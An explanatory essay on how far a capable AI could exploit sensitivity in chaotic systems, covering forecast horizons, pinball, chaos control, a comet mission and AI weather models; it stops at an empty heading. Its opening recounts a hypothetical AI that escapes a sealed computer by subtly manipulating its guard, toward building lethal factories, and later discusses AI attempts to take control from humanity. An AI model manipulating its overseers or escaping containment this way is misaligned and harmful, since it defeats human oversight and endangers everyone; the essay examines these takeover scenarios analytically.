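# How far a capable AI could find small interventions with large effects in complex systems

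## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Complex systems, such as the atmosphere, power grids, stock markets and living cells, have many interacting parts, and a small change in one part sometimes has a large effect on the whole. People who write about the dangers of AI disagree about how far a very capable AI could exploit this. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in cognitive ability but is still bound by physical law.

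Some people expect a capable AI to find long chains of small actions that no human could follow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a typical story. An AI in a sealed computer says something to its guard that slightly alters the guard's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a series of events, beyond human understanding, that ends in factories with the power to kill everyone. The page draws on spoken versions of the story and reports finding no written one, so it is fairer to judge this view by the general idea behind the story. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes domains whose rules people only partly know. In these domains, people might not recognise an AI's solution even if they saw it in advance, just as an 11th-century reader would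 not understand the blueprint for an air conditioner. *Rich domain* adds that the space of strategies in such settings is too large and irregular for humans to search, which makes it hard to declare any goal out of reach. This depends on the domain, and *Strong uncontainability* concedes that no mind, however able, could surprise us at tic-tac-toe.

Critics answer that no intelligence could make the predictions such a plan needs. AI Impacts argues that the chain of events will at some point pass through a process whose future is inherently unpredictable, and that the plan will fail there. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the blog Noahpinion, thinks intelligence has an optimum, near which further improvement is marginal. Some critics also appeal to computational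 irreducibility, which means that nobody can compute a process's outcome faster than by running every step.

### Leverage points

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change has a disproportionately large effect. The systems analyst Donella Meadows popularized the term with her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*. In its opening lines, which appear in Sustainability Leaders Network's *Donella Meadows Publications*, she writes that systems analysts have "a great belief" in such places, whether in a corporation, an economy, a living body or a city.

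Meadows also warned that leverage points are counterintuitive, a view she took from Jay Forrester, with whom she had worked and who founded the computer modelling of social systems at MIT. People close to a system often sense where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. Forrester's example was economic growth. He thought the world's leaders had correctly identified it as a leverage point but were pushing hard for more growth when, according to his model, less was needed. Meadows ranked twelve kinds of place to intervene, but admitted that she had no quick or easy formula for finding them. In another essay, *Dancing With Systems*, she called it a "terrible mistake" to expect computing power to provide the key to prediction and control.

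### Four different tasks

Describing an AI as foreseeing its way to a goal treats several abilities as one. The simplest is predicting what will happen, which needs only a pattern that holds while nobody interferes. Predicting the effect of an action also requires knowledge of causes. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but forcing its needle up does nothing to the storm. A forecaster with an excellent record may therefore know little about what a particular action would change.

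Intervention search is the task of finding, among all possible small actions, one that produces a chosen outcome. This can be much harder than predicting what a given action will do. For example, anyone can test a combination on a six-digit lock in seconds, and knows that the correct one will open it, but there are a million combinations to search.

Steering with feedback means repeatedly acting, observing the result and correcting, rather than taking a single action planned in advance. A helmsman crossing a bay in gusty wind cannot plan every rudder movement beforehand, but can still reach the harbour by correcting the boat's course along the way.

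The sealed AI in the story faces a very demanding search, because it must pick one remark out of all those it could make and cannot influence events afterward. The critics' reply is strong against such a plan but much weaker against an AI that keeps watching and correcting, because that AI never needs to forecast the whole chain of events. It also matters that the agent chooses its own plan. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, observed that a capable system would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

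### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all of this information. This being, now known as Laplace's demon, would be certain of everything, future as well as past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) cites Laplace's passage as the root of the assumption that a superintelligence's power has practically no bounds, and uses chaos to dispute that assumption.

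Chaos is behaviour of a rule-governed system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Exact knowledge of the present would still fix the future, as Laplace thought. Approximate knowledge of the present, however, does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. The rate at which small differences grow is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. An initial error δ grows after a time t to about δe^(λt), where e is roughly 2.718. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast stays useful until δe^(λt) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the formula in the review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*:

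T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When Δ is about as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the forecast horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than historical averages. The initial error enters only through its logarithm, so dividing δ by ten always adds the same amount, ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. Suppose that λ is 1 per day:

| Initial error, as a fraction of the tolerable error | Horizon in days |
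|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 27.6 |

Going from one week to two takes measurements a thousand times better. Going from two weeks to four takes a further millionfold improvement.

*Machine-precision prediction of low-dimensional chaotic systems from noise-free data* (Schötz and Boers, 2026) tests this arithmetic on three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. Schötz and Boers gave their program only past values of the three variables, from which it had to learn the rules. Its forecasts held for 15.7 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ) with data in 32-bit numbers, and for 35.7 with 64-bit numbers. The longer format carries 29 more binary digits, which makes it more than 500 million times as precise. By the formula this should add 29 × ln 2, or 20.1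 Lyapunov times, and the measured gain was 20.0. The program did as well as a solver that had the true equations, so the remaining limit was the error in the starting state. Schötz and Boers conclude that with enough sufficiently precise data one could in principle predict a chaotic system arbitrarily far ahead. That is correct, but their data had no noise, and hardly any measurement of a physical object has sixteen reliable digits.

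Real systems also depart from the formula, because λ is an average over a system's whole history. In Lorenz's equations, as *Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* shows, a tiny error doubles within one unit of time from some starting points and takes two, three or more from others, in an orderly pattern. A forecaster who knows the pattern can tell which forecasts deserve trust. The growth rate may vary with the size of the error too. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate λ(s) for errors of size s:

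T = ∫ d(ln s)/λ(s), with s running from δ to Δ

If λ(s) is the same at every size, this reduces to the simple formula. If large errors grow more slowly than small ones, a forecast from coarse measurements lasts longer than the simple formula implies, but each refinement of the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts an argument that, for the atmosphere, each refinement extends the forecast by half as much as the one before.

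### Why sensitivity alone gives no leverage

The weather's sensitivity to tiny pushes does not guarantee that a clever agent could control it with tiny pushes alone. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the talk that made the butterfly effect famous, pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to cause a tornado, so can all its earlier and later flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of far more powerful creatures, including humans. He also said, in a line that TodayInSci reprints, that a flap can equally well prevent a tornado. He proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less common, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

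Suppose an agent knows the state of a chaotic system to within δ and can give it a single push of size p. By the horizon formula, the push takes a time (1/λ) ln(Δ/p) to grow to Δ, the size of a difference that matters, while the agent's forecast fails after (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). If p is smaller than δ, the forecast fails first. With λ at 1 per day, a push of one millionth of Δ takes 13.8 days to grow to Δ, but an agent that knows the state to within one thousandth of Δ can forecast only 6.9 days ahead. The push changes the outcome, but the agent can't predict how. To choose the outcome, the agent would have to know the state at least to within p and foresee every other disturbance of that size that arrives in the meantime.

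In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter concluded from this that an agent that knows a chaotic system's rules and state can steer it with arbitrarily weak influence. Another held that no agent can control a system beyond its own ability to predict it. Both are right, because an agent that keeps measuring the system only has to predict it until the next measurement. If it measures every day to within a thousandth of Δ, its error grows to only 2.7 thousandths of Δ between measurements, and a push of about that size can cancel the drift, provided the agent can push in the directions in which errors grow. If it goes a week without measuring, the error passes Δ. A third commenter concluded that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it.

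The mathematician Cook, in *The other butterfly effect*, goes further and claims that most small pushes have no effect even in sensitive systems. He offers no evidence, and the claim is wrong for the fine details of a chaotic system, which almost any push eventually changes. It is more plausible for large-scale quantities such as averages, which often barely respond to a single modest push. Cook suspects that the most effective interventions change a system's structure instead of its inputs. A light switch is a better model of a leverage point than a butterfly because a small movement has the same large effect every time, whatever else is going on in the room.

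### How hard the search can be

An agent that can work out the result of any action it tests still has to find the right action. A system with 1,000 switches has about 166 million ways to flip three of them and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten. A computer that tests a million combinations a second would get through every set of three in under three minutes, but would need more than eight billion years for every set of ten.

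A search can be easy even when there are very many possibilities. A road map contains an enormous number of routes between two distant cities, but a navigation device finds the shortest in a moment. Every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its endpoints, so the device can build the answer from shorter routes. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

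NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, then unless a fast general method exists, every method will be slow or wrong on some instances, but those instances may be common or rare. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found the shortest one through a particular set of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in the typical case, because a cipher is worthless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. A proof that intervention search is NP-hard for some class of systems therefore gives the owner of one particular system only limited assurance that dangerous interventions in it are hard to find. An attacker also needs to find only one good intervention, not necessarily the best, while an owner who wants to show that no dangerous intervention exists has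 to rule out all of them.

### Error that knowledge removes and error that it does not

Forecasters in any field make errors, and the dispute turns on how much of that error a better mind could remove. Irreducible error is what remains however good the forecaster, given the information obtainable. Statisticians write an outcome as Y = f(X) + u. Here X is the available information, f(X) is the best possible forecast from it, and u is the part of the outcome on which X has no bearing. A forecaster who uses some other rule g has an expected squared error of

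(f(X) − g(X))² + Var(u)

Study, computing power and intelligence can reduce the first term to zero, but they don't change the second, the variance of u. New information can shrink the second term, because its size depends on what X contains. For example, someone who isn't allowed to lift a cup can only guess which face of the coin under it is up, while someone who lifts the cup can see. Heninger and Johnson list sources of both kinds of uncertainty: instruments of finite precision, theories applied outside the range where they have been tested, rounding in computation, outside forces, and thermal and quantum noise. Engineers can improve the instruments and the computation. Quantum uncertainty sets a lower limit on the uncertainty that remains, and chaos can amplify it to a visible size surprisingly quickly. Heninger and Johnson grant that even then the statistics of a chaotic motion are often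 predictable when its details are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns there that humans have missed.

Even when a large irreducible error prevents any mind from forecasting well, humans may still forecast worse than the best possible forecaster. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make planning impossible for people, who nevertheless plan with some success. The critics' conclusion would follow only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and the essay finds no reason to think they have. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and similarly concludes that prediction has real limits but that an AI could still improve substantially on human thinking, perhaps even in domains where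 people now fail. Neither work measures the gap between human forecasts and the best possible ones, and no theorem about chaos gives its size. Measuring it requires comparing forecasters and methods on a particular system.

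## Pinball and spacecraft: predicting chaos and steering it

A ball bouncing between three round posts is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Heninger (2023) calculates how many bounces ahead anyone could predict such a ball, and infers that this limits the skill of any intelligence. The limit on prediction is real, but the inference about skill is much weaker, because a player who can hit the ball again doesn't need to predict its path very far ahead.

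### The pinball calculation

Heninger reduces the top of a pinball table to three identical disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed is constant. The player launches the ball and wants it to stay between the disks for as many bounces as possible.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ and R is the disk's radius, and leaves at an angle 2θ to the line along which it came. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db₀ to the side, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db₀/(R cos θ). After the bounce the two paths diverge at an angle 2dθ. The next disk is at least a distance L away, so by the time the balls reach it their separation is

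db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db₀/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db₀

The last step holds because a cosine is never greater than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows in 12 bounces to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

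Better measurement buys very little:

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 |
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 12 |

A player who launches the ball to within an atom's width instead of a millimetre is ten million times more precise, but can predict only ten more bounces. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people can after eight bounces, by designing sharper cameras or machining the parts more exactly. Thinking harder about the rules would not help, because they are only school geometry.

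Heninger calls 12 bounces a limit in principle because he expects Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to take effect at the scale of an atom. Under that principle, the more exactly the ball's position is fixed, the less definite its velocity becomes. But a limit of 12 is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows a launch error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which raises the limit to about 22 bounces. Nobody could build a launcher that precise, since the atoms in the ball and the disks vibrate by far more than that. Heninger's main point still holds, because even such a launcher would gain only ten more bounces.

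### From prediction to skill

Heninger and Johnson turn this kind of result into a general argument about intelligence. Laid out in order, it runs as follows:

1. No agent, however intelligent, can predict the details of a chaotic system beyond the forecast horizon.
2. Skill at many tasks requires predicting what would follow from each available choice.
3. If those consequences pass through a chaotic system, there is a ceiling on how skilled any agent can be.
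4. Where humans are already close to the ceiling, a superintelligence would have little advantage over them.

Heninger and Johnson give their superintelligence unlimited computing power and memory, so any ceiling they find also applies to every weaker system. According to AI Impacts, the ceiling matters for safety because people who were already near it on many skills might not be at much of a disadvantage if an AI tried to take control from humanity. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate.

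They concede that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability. They also concede that an agent can coarse-grain a chaotic system, replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only large-scale quantities, if the statistics of the motion remain predictable. But in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, and in others they depend on how the system started.

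Heninger also concedes that some people play pinball much better than others, which would be hard to explain if the game were as unpredictable as the calculation implies. According to Heninger, professionals catch the ball with the flippers, the levers at the bottom of the table, and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They earn most of their points where the motion is not chaotic. He regards this as support for his argument, since players have to turn to the non-chaotic parts of the game to improve.

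### What the replies defeat

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the same fact refutes the argument. Heninger draws a conclusion about players from premises about a table with no player. His calculation doesn't give the highest score a player could reach, and Branwen points out that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from an answer of 120 bounces or 1,200. Branwen says professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on. They may find this boring, but an AI could pursue a high score without enjoying the game.

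Branwen adds that an agent can ignore any part of the world it has no reason to enter. If one action leads into complete chaos and another always earns the largest possible reward, the best policy is to always take the second and learn nothing about the first. An agent that badly wanted a high score could also go outside the game by steering the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine, or paying a professional to play.

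These points show that skill doesn't require predicting the chaotic part of a system. The professional players Heninger describes have a strategy that works consistently, although he writes that nobody can plan one without prediction. They predict the ball's short, regular flight from flipper to ramp, and play so that they rarely have to predict anything else.

Branwen also argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor, would escape within milliseconds if nothing controlled it, yet fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough, without any measurement of the pendulum's position.

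Heninger's table can put numbers on this trade. Suppose the player may nudge the ball sideways, and measures its position each time with an error δ. If the player corrects the ball once every k bounces, the error has grown to at least 5ᵏδ by the next correction, and the nudge has to be about that large:

| Measurement error | Correcting every bounce | Every 3 bounces | Every 6 bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
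| 0.1 mm | 0.5 mm | 12.5 mm | ball lost |
| 0.001 mm | 0.005 mm | 0.125 mm | 15.6 mm |

A player who measures to a tenth of a millimetre and corrects at every bounce needs nudges of only half a millimetre. One who measures a hundred times more precisely but corrects only every sixth bounce needs nudges about thirty times larger. Both can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, past Heninger's 12 bounces.

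Between the three disks, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so a player cannot wait for a less sensitive stretch. The player has to keep correcting or keep the ball out of the area. This example does not fit Branwen's claim that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points on its path must be extremely insensitive at others, so that an agent can watch for the sensitive points and avoid them. Error growth is uneven in many chaotic systems, however, including Lorenz's equations.

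*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument proves too much, because it would rule out human planning as well. This is a good objection to anyone who infers from the existence of a ceiling that humans are near it, since the pinball calculation does not show how near they are. It is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim a low ceiling only for some tasks. The essay adds that a repaired argument would have to leave room for the progress people will still make, and would also have to rule out every way an AI could avoid or alter the chaotic systems in its path.

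Neither reply removes the limit on prediction, which still counts against the sealed AI with its one remark to the guard. That AI is like a pinball player who launches the ball and needs it to hit a particular disk on the thirtieth bounce. Feedback can also work against an agent. People who are close to a system and correct it often can cancel a distant agent's small push before it grows, and this takes much less foresight than choosing the push did.

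### How to control chaos with small nudges

Physicists have had a general method for this kind of steering since *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990). A chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, motions that would repeat exactly if nothing disturbed them. These orbits are unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but as it wanders it eventually passes close to each of them. The controller picks a useful orbit, waits until the system comes near it, and slightly adjusts some setting so that the system moves onto the orbit instead of away from it. Whenever the system starts to drift off, the controller nudges it again.

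Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, a one-line equation that biologists have used as a crude model of an animal population:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r represents how fast the animals breed. At r = 3.8 the population varies chaotically from one generation to the next. A population of 0.7368 would stay at that level forever, and one of 0.3737 would alternate between 0.3737 and 0.8894, but both patterns are unstable.

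Suppose a controller wants to hold the population at 0.7368 and can change r by no more than 0.03, which is less than one per cent. Near this value, each generation multiplies an error by −1.8, so the error grows and switches sides. Raising r by a small amount Δr adds about 0.194Δr to the next generation. The two effects cancel if

Δr = 1.8(xₙ − 0.7368)/0.194 ≈ 9.28(xₙ − 0.7368)

The controller calculates Δr in every generation. If the result is larger than 0.03 in either direction, the controller leaves r alone and waits. Suppose the population now happens to reach 0.7400. The rule gives Δr = 0.029, which is within the limit, and control begins:

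| Generation | Without control | With control | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | +0.0293 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.7181 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.6746 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |
| 7 | 0.5258 | 0.7368 | almost 0 |

Once the population is on target, the controller needs only enough force to cancel new disturbances. To switch to the alternating pattern, the controller stops, waits for the population to pass near 0.3737 or 0.8894, and applies the same rule with different numbers.

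The smaller the allowed nudge, the longer the wait before control can begin. With a limit of 0.03, the population must first come within about 0.003 of the target. If it visited all parts of its range equally often, that would happen about once in 120 generations, and a limit ten times smaller would make the wait ten times longer. In systems with more variables, the wait can grow faster. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the wait and tested it on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, using 128 random starting points. For that map, a nudge ten times smaller means a wait about 15 times longer, and the simulations followed the predicted trend with some scatter. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the target most of the time but occasionally broke away, and control had to be re-established.

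The controller can shorten the wait by also nudging the system on its way to the target, a technique called targeting. This works because the system is sensitive enough that a tiny early push soon makes a large difference to where it goes. In one example in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the uncontrolled system would typically need 10¹⁰ units of time to come near the target, and targeting brought it there in about ten. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that a simple form of targeting also works despite noise.

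Prediction can also make up for slow reactions. Some systems complete a cycle before a controller can measure them, work out the nudge and apply it. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating each nudge one or more cycles ahead. The controller gains time but relies on an older measurement, whose error has had longer to grow. Their formulas describe Branwen's trade-off between speed and foresight.

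Chaos can therefore make a system easier to steer. If a system has settled into a stable cycle, a small change in a setting alters the cycle only slightly, so getting very different behaviour takes a large change. In a chaotic system, small changes can produce many different behaviours. The encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) gives the example of a chemical reactor with a chaotic output. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output is a weighted average of what it would produce on each of its periodic orbits. Unless all the orbits are equally productive, some must yield more than the uncontrolled reactor does on average, and small movements of a valve could hold the reactor on one of those.

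A controller looking for a good orbit can check the few short ones first, because Ott reports that the best performance, or something close to it, usually occurs on a short orbit. Nobody could examine all the long ones, since the number of orbits grows exponentially with their length. The controller also does not need the system's equations, because a record of one measured quantity is often enough to locate the orbits and work out the nudges. Experimenters have used the method on a vibrating metal ribbon, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue.

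The method can hold a system only in patterns the system already contains, and the adjustable setting has to act in the direction in which errors grow. Most of the successes also involved systems that a few variables could describe. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered it an open question how to control patterns in chaotic systems that extend through space, such as turbulent fluids, where errors can grow in different regions at the same time.

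### How a spacecraft with little fuel reached a comet

In the early 1980s NASA engineers used small pushes to steer a spacecraft through a far larger chaotic system. ISEE-3 had left Earth in August 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. According to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, it circled a point 1.5 million km from Earth toward the Sun and completed its main mission there in 1981. Robert Farquhar, the mission's flight director, proposed sending it on to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, which no spacecraft had been designed to visit.

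The spacecraft had spare fuel. It had carried 94 kg of hydrazine in case the launch rocket put it badly off course, but the rocket performed well (Brandt, *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley*). Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015) gives the original load as 91 kg and says three quarters of it remained after the main mission, which would be about 68 kg. The trip to the comet must have used less than that, because the thrusters could still fire in 2014. Even 68 kg was only a seventh of the spacecraft's launch mass, and Fanelli and Morris (1985), in *ICE Encounter Operations*, state that the remaining fuel was not enough to reach the comet without help.

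The help came from the Moon's gravity. A spacecraft that passes close to the Moon can gain speed by taking a tiny amount of energy from the Moon's motion around the Earth. On 10 June 1982 the engineers began moving ISEE-3 back towards Earth, and over the next year and a half it looped through the space around the Earth and the Moon, flying past the Moon five times. On the last pass, on 22 December 1983, it came within 120 km of the surface, and its speed rose from about 4,800 to 8,000 km/h. It left the Earth-Moon system for an orbit around the Sun, renamed the International Cometary Explorer (ICE).

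A flyby is rather like one of Heninger's disks, because a small error on the way in becomes a larger error in direction on the way out. An error of one centimetre per second in the spacecraft's speed, uncorrected for 30 days, shifts its position by 26 km, which is a serious error for a flyby at a height of 120 km. The engineers used later burns to correct the course rather than relying on the first. Published counts of the engine burns range from 15 to the 37 given by HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*. According to the lower count, the engineers had planned only four of the 15 in advance.

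The engineers kept correcting the course after the spacecraft left the Moon behind. Astronomers had observed the comet on and off since 1900, and when they found it again in April 1984, it was within four arcseconds of its predicted position, about a five-hundredth of the Moon's apparent width. According to Fanelli and Morris, the engineers made a major course change on 5 June 1985, after two months of new observations had refined the comet's orbit, and smaller ones on 9 July and 6 September. The last was aimed at a point 7,815 km from the comet's nucleus. On 11 September the spacecraft became the first to visit a comet, flying through its tail at a distance from the nucleus that NASA gives as 7,862 km. It missed its aim by about 50 km, at a distance of 70 million km from Earth.

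Ott argues that the mission succeeded because a spacecraft's motion under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon is chaotic, so small burns could lead to very different later paths. The mission was an early case of targeting, although the engineers planned it years before anyone published the method under that name. *The Flight of ISEE-3/ICE* (Farquhar, 1998) lists later missions for which the spacecraft's lunar flybys and its orbit around an empty point in space prepared the way.

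Several conditions made the flight possible. The engineers knew the equations of gravity almost exactly and could test a burn on a computer before ordering it. An AI might not need to be given such equations, since Schötz and Boers' program learned the rules of a chaotic system from data alone, but their data had no noise. Tracking was also precise. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) reports errors of 0.1 to 10 km in position and 0.3 to 2 cm per second in speed. The engineers also had time to react, because the spacecraft's errors took days or weeks to become serious, whereas a pinball reaches the next disk in a fraction of a second.

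The search for a route was hard but manageable. Muhonen, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reports that while looking for the five-flyby route, the team also found several others that would have worked, though less well. To save fuel, the team scheduled burns for when the spacecraft was closest to Earth and moving fastest, because the same burn changes a spacecraft's energy more at high speed.

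Finally, almost nothing except gravity acted on the spacecraft between burns, so outside disturbances added few new errors. Its surroundings didn't respond to the plan either, since the Moon and the comet would have followed the same paths whatever the engineers did.

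## Weather: better forecasts and attempts at steering

The atmosphere is a harder case than the space between the Earth and the Moon. Its motions range in size from the jet stream to a gust at a street corner, no network of instruments can measure them all, and errors in the small motions spread to the large ones. Even so, forecasters have extended useful forecasts to about nine days, and AI models now outperform the best physics-based programs on many measures while using a small fraction of the computing power. Steering the weather with small, calculated pushes has so far worked only in simulations.

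### Where the two-week limit comes from

Lorenz (1963) gave a reason to think the weather is unstable. If similar states of the atmosphere always stayed similar, then whenever the weather came close to an earlier state, it would repeat what had followed. It doesn't, so similar states must eventually diverge. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that this argument doesn't establish how soon they diverge enough to spoil a forecast.

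Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in a computer model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. That growth rate alone would not make two weeks a fixed limit, because by the horizon formula each halving of the initial error would add five days.

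Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, gave a reason to expect a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In his simplified model of turbulence, errors in small swirls grow faster than errors in large ones, and errors at each size spread to larger sizes. Measuring smaller and smaller swirls therefore extends the forecast by less and less. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, give the example of thunderstorms, which change in less than an hour, so observing the details of individual storms would extend a forecast by no more than that.

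How quickly the gains shrink depends on how much energy the small swirls carry. At sizes below about 400 km, turbulence theory makes the lifetime of a swirl roughly proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest swirl they can measure, they gain only 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times as much as they did from the previous halving. If the first halving gains one day, then endless halving gains

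1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

| Halvings of the smallest measured size | Total gain if every halving gains a day | Total gain if each gains 0.63 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 3 | 3 days | 2.0 days |
| 5 | 5 days | 2.4 days |
| 10 | 10 days | 2.7 days |

At larger scales, the atmosphere's energy follows a different pattern, in which big and small swirls last about equally long. The middle column, which has no fixed limit, is the better guide at those scales. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz meant his famous phrase to describe the fixed limit, not sensitivity in general.

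Lorenz's model was crude. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that does not suit them. But more realistic simulations also point to a limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran forecasts in ICON, a physics-based model, with ten sizes of starting error, from the size typical of today's forecasts down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the error to a tenth of today's size lengthened the forecasts at the steady rate that the simple formula predicts. Below a tenth, the gains shrank, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The limit would be somewhat longer for a user who tolerates more error.

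Selz and Craig also describe how a tiny error grows first in storms and heavy rain, and completely rearranges the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then carry it into the surroundings, where it grows with the large weather systems. In their most detailed simulation, errors a thousandth of today's size grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, measured by the variance of the wind.

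Today's forecasts start with errors so large that this early stage hardly matters. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that errors in the large-scale weather, rather than in the smallest swirls, may often limit regional forecasts. Better measurement can therefore still extend forecasts by several days. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that a tenfold reduction in initial error would extend forecast skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days.

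### What forecasts achieve now

For several decades, global forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast is now roughly as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Better satellites, better models and faster computers all contributed.

AI weather models reached a similar standard with a different method. A physics-based program solves equations for the motion of air, heat and water. An AI model is a neural network that learns from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually 6 to 24 hours. To forecast ten days ahead, it takes many steps in a row. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based forecasting system.

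Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, was the first AI model to slightly outperform ECMWF's. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures. One such measure, the anomaly correlation, compares the forecast's departures from the seasonal average with the departures that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually consider a forecast useful if it scores above 0.6. Pangu-Weather's forecasts of pressure patterns about 5.5 km up stay above 0.6 for 9.3 days.

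This success overturned researchers' earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. They had assumed that the forecaster would look for a past day when the whole atmosphere was almost the same as today. Neural networks need far less data, partly because they can apply what they learn from an event in one region to similar events elsewhere.

Beyond two weeks, AI models do best when they leave out the details. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year each. Such models forecast well up to 15 days, but in longer runs they often become unstable, drift, or fail to reproduce the seasons. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, instead trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather, which is a form of coarse-graining. It did about as well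 as ECMWF's physics-based system overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. The model in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) also matches ECMWF's long-range system. It was trained on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model, and it forecasts the distant date in a single step. These forecasts can help a farmer or a power company plan for a dry month, but they don't give the weather on a particular afternoon.

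### Good forecasts for a month, found in hindsight

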